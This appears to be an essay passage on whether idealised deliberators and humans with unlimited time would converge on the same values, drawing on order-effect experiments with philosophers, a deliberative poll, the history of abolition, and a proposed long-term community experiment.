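An idealised world and unhurried humans with identical concerns could choose different futures because they discussed different pairs of options first. This can happen if each group compares two options at a time, keeps the one that most considerations favour, and drops the other for good. If most considerations favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, the option left out of the first comparison always wins, although nobody has made a mistake. For example, if a group starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

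Careful people would notice the problem and bring back the options they had dropped. But they would then keep returning to the same options, and unlimited time would not help them settle on one.

They could remove the dependence on order by scoring the options instead of just ranking them. Suppose A scores 10 points for variety, B 4 and C 0. For suffering, B scores 7, C 5 and A 0, and for keeping options open, C scores 6, A 5 and B 0. The totals are 15 for A, 11 for B and 11 for C, so A wins in any order. However, if another society thinks suffering matters twice as much, its totals are 15, 18 and 16, and B wins. The two societies still disagree unless reflection also leads them to the same weights.

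### Waiting until views settle

Christiano hoped to deal with this by letting deliberation run until we'd expect it to have converged adequately. This approach doesn't require a theory of how people's minds work.

When someone wanted to infer a group's utility function from its behaviour, Christiano objected that a real committee usually hasn't reached an efficient compromise, so its decisions don't reveal one. He added that assuming the committee had already converged avoided the difficulty. A similar objection applies to his own approach, which assumes that the committee will converge if it keeps talking.

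The other participant made the same assumption in an example about an alien species that reveres red cubes, abhors blue eggs, and disagrees about blue cubes. The participant stipulated that with enough time the aliens would decide to revere blue cubes as well. If that is true, a clever AI can predict it. But if half of their possible discussions would end in reverence and half in disgust, there is no single verdict for the AI to predict.

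Views can also settle without converging. In the galaxies example, a society that starts with A and B ends up with C and never reconsiders it, while one that starts with B and C ends up with A. Each society appears to have finished thinking, so finding out whether reflection converges requires comparing at least two deliberations, however long each lasts.

### How close the choices would have to be

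Two societies could agree about nearly everything and still choose futures of very different value. *No easy eutopia* defines a mostly-great future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. It sets the value of extinction at zero and uses gambles to measure the value of other futures, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if you'd be indifferent between getting it for certain and a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

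*No easy eutopia* then models a future's value as the product of independent factors, such as how people treat digital minds, how varied lives are, and how many people exist. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

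Suppose humans with unlimited time score 0.9 on all five factors, and the idealised world scores the same except for 0.1 on digital minds. If we multiply the factors, the humans' future is worth 0.9^5, or 0.59, and the idealised world's is worth 0.9^4 × 0.1, or 0.07. If we average them instead, the figures are 0.90 and 0.74, and the disagreement matters much less. The large gap therefore depends mostly on multiplying the factors, which not all moral views support.

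*No easy eutopia* gives other reasons to think that the target is narrow. On views that value each additional galaxy as much as the last, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Many views that put a ceiling on value are also hard to satisfy, because they count good and bad things separately. Suppose a happy civilisation around a single star gets at least halfway to the ceiling for good things, and an equal amount of bad gets at least halfway to an equally distant floor. A civilisation that fills all 10^22 reachable stars but uses one of them for something that bad then loses at least half of the achievable value.

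Some views, such as those that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, don't require the idealised world and the humans to agree so exactly. *No easy eutopia* considers these views a small and rather implausible group, partly because they imply that a tiny shift in the balance can turn a future from worthless to nearly ideal.

### Whether people would get there

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought argues that this is weak evidence of convergence, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters will both build hospitals. But with enough technology, the first might want to fill the galaxies with beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences to satisfy, and the second would regard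 that as a waste.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values could move much further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Forethought therefore describes reflection as at least partly a random walk.

How far apart two people's values end up after reflection depends on whether anything draws them together. Suppose two people start from the same spot and each takes one-metre steps in random directions. After n steps, the typical distance between them is √(2n) metres, which is 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. If they also both move 1% of the way towards the same landmark before each step, the typical distance eventually levels off at about 10 metres, even if they started a mile apart.

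If good arguments have a weak but steady influence, as MacAskill believes, then over unlimited time they could keep the values of the idealised world and the humans fairly close together, though not identical. Even a small remaining difference would matter if only a very narrow range of values is good enough.

Without moral realism, it is hard to say what would lead people with different starting points to the same values. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters". If two societies independently have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they have about a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten. With 50 questions, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

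If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for people to converge on, but they may not want to adopt it, as in the helium example. Forethought expects that view to seem weird or even alien to most people, and compares explaining it to them with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Humans with unlimited time would at least have long enough to hear the explanation.

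Even if careful reflection could show everyone what is good, they would still have to care about it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible path. On this view, a civilisation that achieved 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it if the knowledge would change the dictator's motives.

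A permanent dictatorship probably counts as a catastrophe, so the benchmark would rule it out. But a free society could also permanently commit its resources to its present values before hearing the arguments against them. An idealised world could do the same, unless its designers chose people who were unusually willing to change their minds.

Wealth also doesn't seem to make people care much more about doing good. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But billionaires are an unusual group with businesses to run, so this is weak evidence about people who have had everything they want for a thousand years.

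MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments for convergence and compromise, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them more closely. These are personal judgements about our actual future, in which people may make permanent decisions too early, so humans with unlimited time should do better.

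MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that we have an 80% chance of survival and that the future, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the risk of extinction then gains 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible gains 80% × 90%, or 72%. Safety alone therefore gains the humans in the benchmark only 2%, and most of the remaining possible gain depends on how well they use their time.

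### Compromise without agreement

People whose values never converge can still make deals. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy, both get almost everything they want. Forethought considers this kind of trade a more likely route to a mostly-great future than universal agreement.

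For trade to help, someone has to hold the right view and own something to trade with. Forethought considers a minority that could be as small as one person in a million. That is 8,000 people among eight billion humans, but a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. An idealised world grown from a single emulated person could therefore lack a view that real humans would have brought to the negotiations, unless someone inside thought of it independently.

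Trade works badly when groups each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, or when people make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If the inhabitants of an idealised world owned nothing in our universe, they might avoid such threats, though they could still threaten to block an agreement.

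### Experiments on moral philosophers

If training and reflection made moral judgements independent of the order in which people consider cases, that order should not affect professional philosophers' judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Participants judged pairs of moral dilemmas, including two versions of the trolley problem. In "switch", a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. In "push", the bystander saves the five by pushing someone in front of the trolley.

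Participants judged push and switch equivalent more often if they saw push first. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, explains that opinions about push are fairly stable, while opinions about switch tend to shift to match the preceding judgment.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases on a seven-point scale. Instead of the "push" case, some saw a "drop" case, in which a lever drops the victim in front of the trolley. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least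 15 seconds before answering.

| Study and participants | Rated the pair the same, switch first | Rated the pair the same, switch second |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| 2012, philosophy PhDs with a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| 2012, other academics | 55% | 71% |
| 2012, non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| 2015, everyone who saw push and switch | 24% | 45% |
| 2015, everyone who saw drop and switch | 46% | 70% |
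| 2015, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |

The instructions roughly doubled the time people took but didn't measurably reduce the order effect. Nor did familiarity with the problem, expertise in it, or a stable opinion beforehand.

Wording mattered even more. Participants were told that a disaster was expected to kill a number of people, and chose between a plan that would certainly save some of them and a gamble that would save either all or none. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects.

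This is good evidence that expertise and a minute or two of thought don't remove order effects. It is weaker evidence that an early judgement changes what people finally conclude, because they could reconsider the cases in every order. An early judgement has a lasting effect only if it influences something people use later, such as a general principle.

In the 2012 study, the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers accepted that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. After one order 62% accepted the principle, and after the other 46% did. In 2015 there was no detectable difference, with figures of 59% and 62%. However, the cases philosophers saw did affect their views on another principle. Of those who saw the drop case, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them less directly, compared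 with 22% of those who saw the push case. Early examples can therefore influence which principles people later accept, at least for a few minutes, but the effect is not reliable.

### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls give people more time. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room, in which a representative sample of 526 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. Participants read balanced briefings, questioned experts, and discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

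Republicans and Democrats started out strongly opposed on 26 of the proposals. An early count in Stanford News (2021) found that the parties moved closer on 22 of these, and that 19 of those shifts were statistically significant. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of significant changes at 20. The control group hardly changed.

The researchers surveyed both groups again about ten months later. They had combined the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and the participants' averages had mostly gone back towards where they began:

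| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five areas | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Deliberation seems to have had no lasting effect on participants' policy views compared with the control group. But participants remained more engaged in politics, and this affected how they voted a year later. Fishkin and colleagues point out that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh, so it still serves its purpose if those opinions later fade.

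The fading matters more for convergence. The participants had heard the arguments on both sides, but their views drifted back towards their earlier positions once they returned to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. This suggests that surroundings strongly influence what people believe, which makes it harder to expect an idealised world and real humans to agree when their surroundings are so different. However, humans with unlimited time could keep returning to the arguments, and we can't tell from one weekend what regular practice would do.

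Even the movement during the weekend isn't quite the kind of convergence that parity needs, because everyone read the same briefings and many of them talked to one another, so they could have moved closer by influencing each other. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. Discussion seems to be essential to changing minds, but the idealised world and unhurried humans can't talk to each other.

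### Whether abolition was an accident

The best-known historical example is the abolition of slavery, which people practised for thousands of years and every country has now outlawed. If societies that reasoned separately all rejected slavery, that would be strong evidence that reflection leads to the same values.

Countries did not each decide to abolish slavery through separate reasoning. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then pressed other countries to do the same, so abolitions that spread this way add little to Britain's own as evidence that reflection leads to the same values. Forethought gives this as an example of power, rather than reflection, changing prevailing views. Another example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

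Historians still disagree about why Britain abolished the slave trade and slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery fell once it no longer suited British capitalism. If so, a society with a different economy might have kept slavery despite hearing the same arguments. Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, which would mean that moral conviction can overcome profit. Christopher Leslie Brown has more recently argued that the British campaign owed much to the crisis of the American Revolution, and so might not have arisen when it did, or at all. If he is also right, that conviction depended partly on the war in America.

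Forethought suggests that the wider trend towards liberal values might be a single historical development that could have gone another way, for example if China had industrialised first. The trend might also result from industrial economies rewarding liberal attitudes, or from trade rewarding conformity. People with modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. It is also unclear whether the trend is continuing. In a 2024 study of surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that national values had moved further apart overall.

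Even if abolition shows that moral progress is reliable, the same process may not work for everyone. Enslaved people, women and workers fought for their own rights, but chickens can't, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Humans with unlimited time might therefore converge on how to treat those who can argue for their own interests, while their treatment of everyone else continued to depend on chance.

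### From a weekend to a million years

Short studies can reveal biases and show which remedies fail quickly, but they can't show where reflection ends up, because processes that lead to very different places can look the same at first. After 10 steps, the two walkers in the example are typically 4.5 metres apart if nothing draws them together and 4.3 metres apart if the landmark does, a difference hardly any experiment could detect. After 10,000 steps, the distances are 141 metres and 10 metres.

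A better test would use independent groups and run for much longer. Researchers could set up 40 communities of 50 people, with no contact between communities. Half would start with mostly secular liberals and half with mostly religious traditionalists. Within each half, ten communities would discuss a list of moral questions in one order and ten in the reverse order. All would have the same library of facts. Researchers would also track similar communities that don't deliberate, to measure how much views would have changed anyway.

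The researchers would have to choose a measure of distance before they started. Fishkin and colleagues count two parties as less polarised if they end up on the same side of an issue, even if the gap between them has grown. That is a reasonable way to measure political conflict, but not convergence. A simpler measure asks each community to divide 100 units of resources among several possible futures. If p and q are two communities' divisions, the distance between them is

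D = ½ × sum over futures of |p − q|

If one community gives 60 units to separate lives, 10 to the single mind and 30 to untouched galaxies, and another gives 20, 50 and 30 to the same three uses, the two communities are 40 units apart.

If the target is narrow, a small distance could still hide a large loss. So the researchers should also ask each community what chance of its own plan, with extinction otherwise, would be as good as another community's plan for certain. If the answer is 30%, the other plan achieves only 30% of what the community wants. The results would then distinguish four possibilities:

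| Communities compared | Convergence | Order matters | Starting view matters | Random drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting view, same order | Close | Close | Close | Far apart |
| Same starting view, different order | Close | Far apart | Close | Far apart |
| Different starting view, same order | Close | Close | Far apart | Far apart |

Measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years would help to show what happens later. In a pure random walk, the distance between communities that started together grows by about 41% each time the period doubles. If something draws them together, the distance levels off. Thirty-two years is very short compared with a million, but a clear levelling-off would be much better evidence than any result from a weekend.

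The researchers could compare an idealised world with humans more directly by having half of the communities of each kind make decisions about money they will live on, and the other half about money for strangers. If both halves reached the same conclusions, having no stake in the answer would seem less of an advantage. The researchers could also give some communities a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw and see how many eventually found it. Without such a test, they couldn't tell whether communities that agreed had found the right answer or made the same mistake.

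Humans with unlimited time could test for this convergence on a far larger scale. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let each person run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years from a different starting point. But if the same AI simulated all of them, the way it argues could lead them to the same values, so people would need to repeat the test with separately built AIs.
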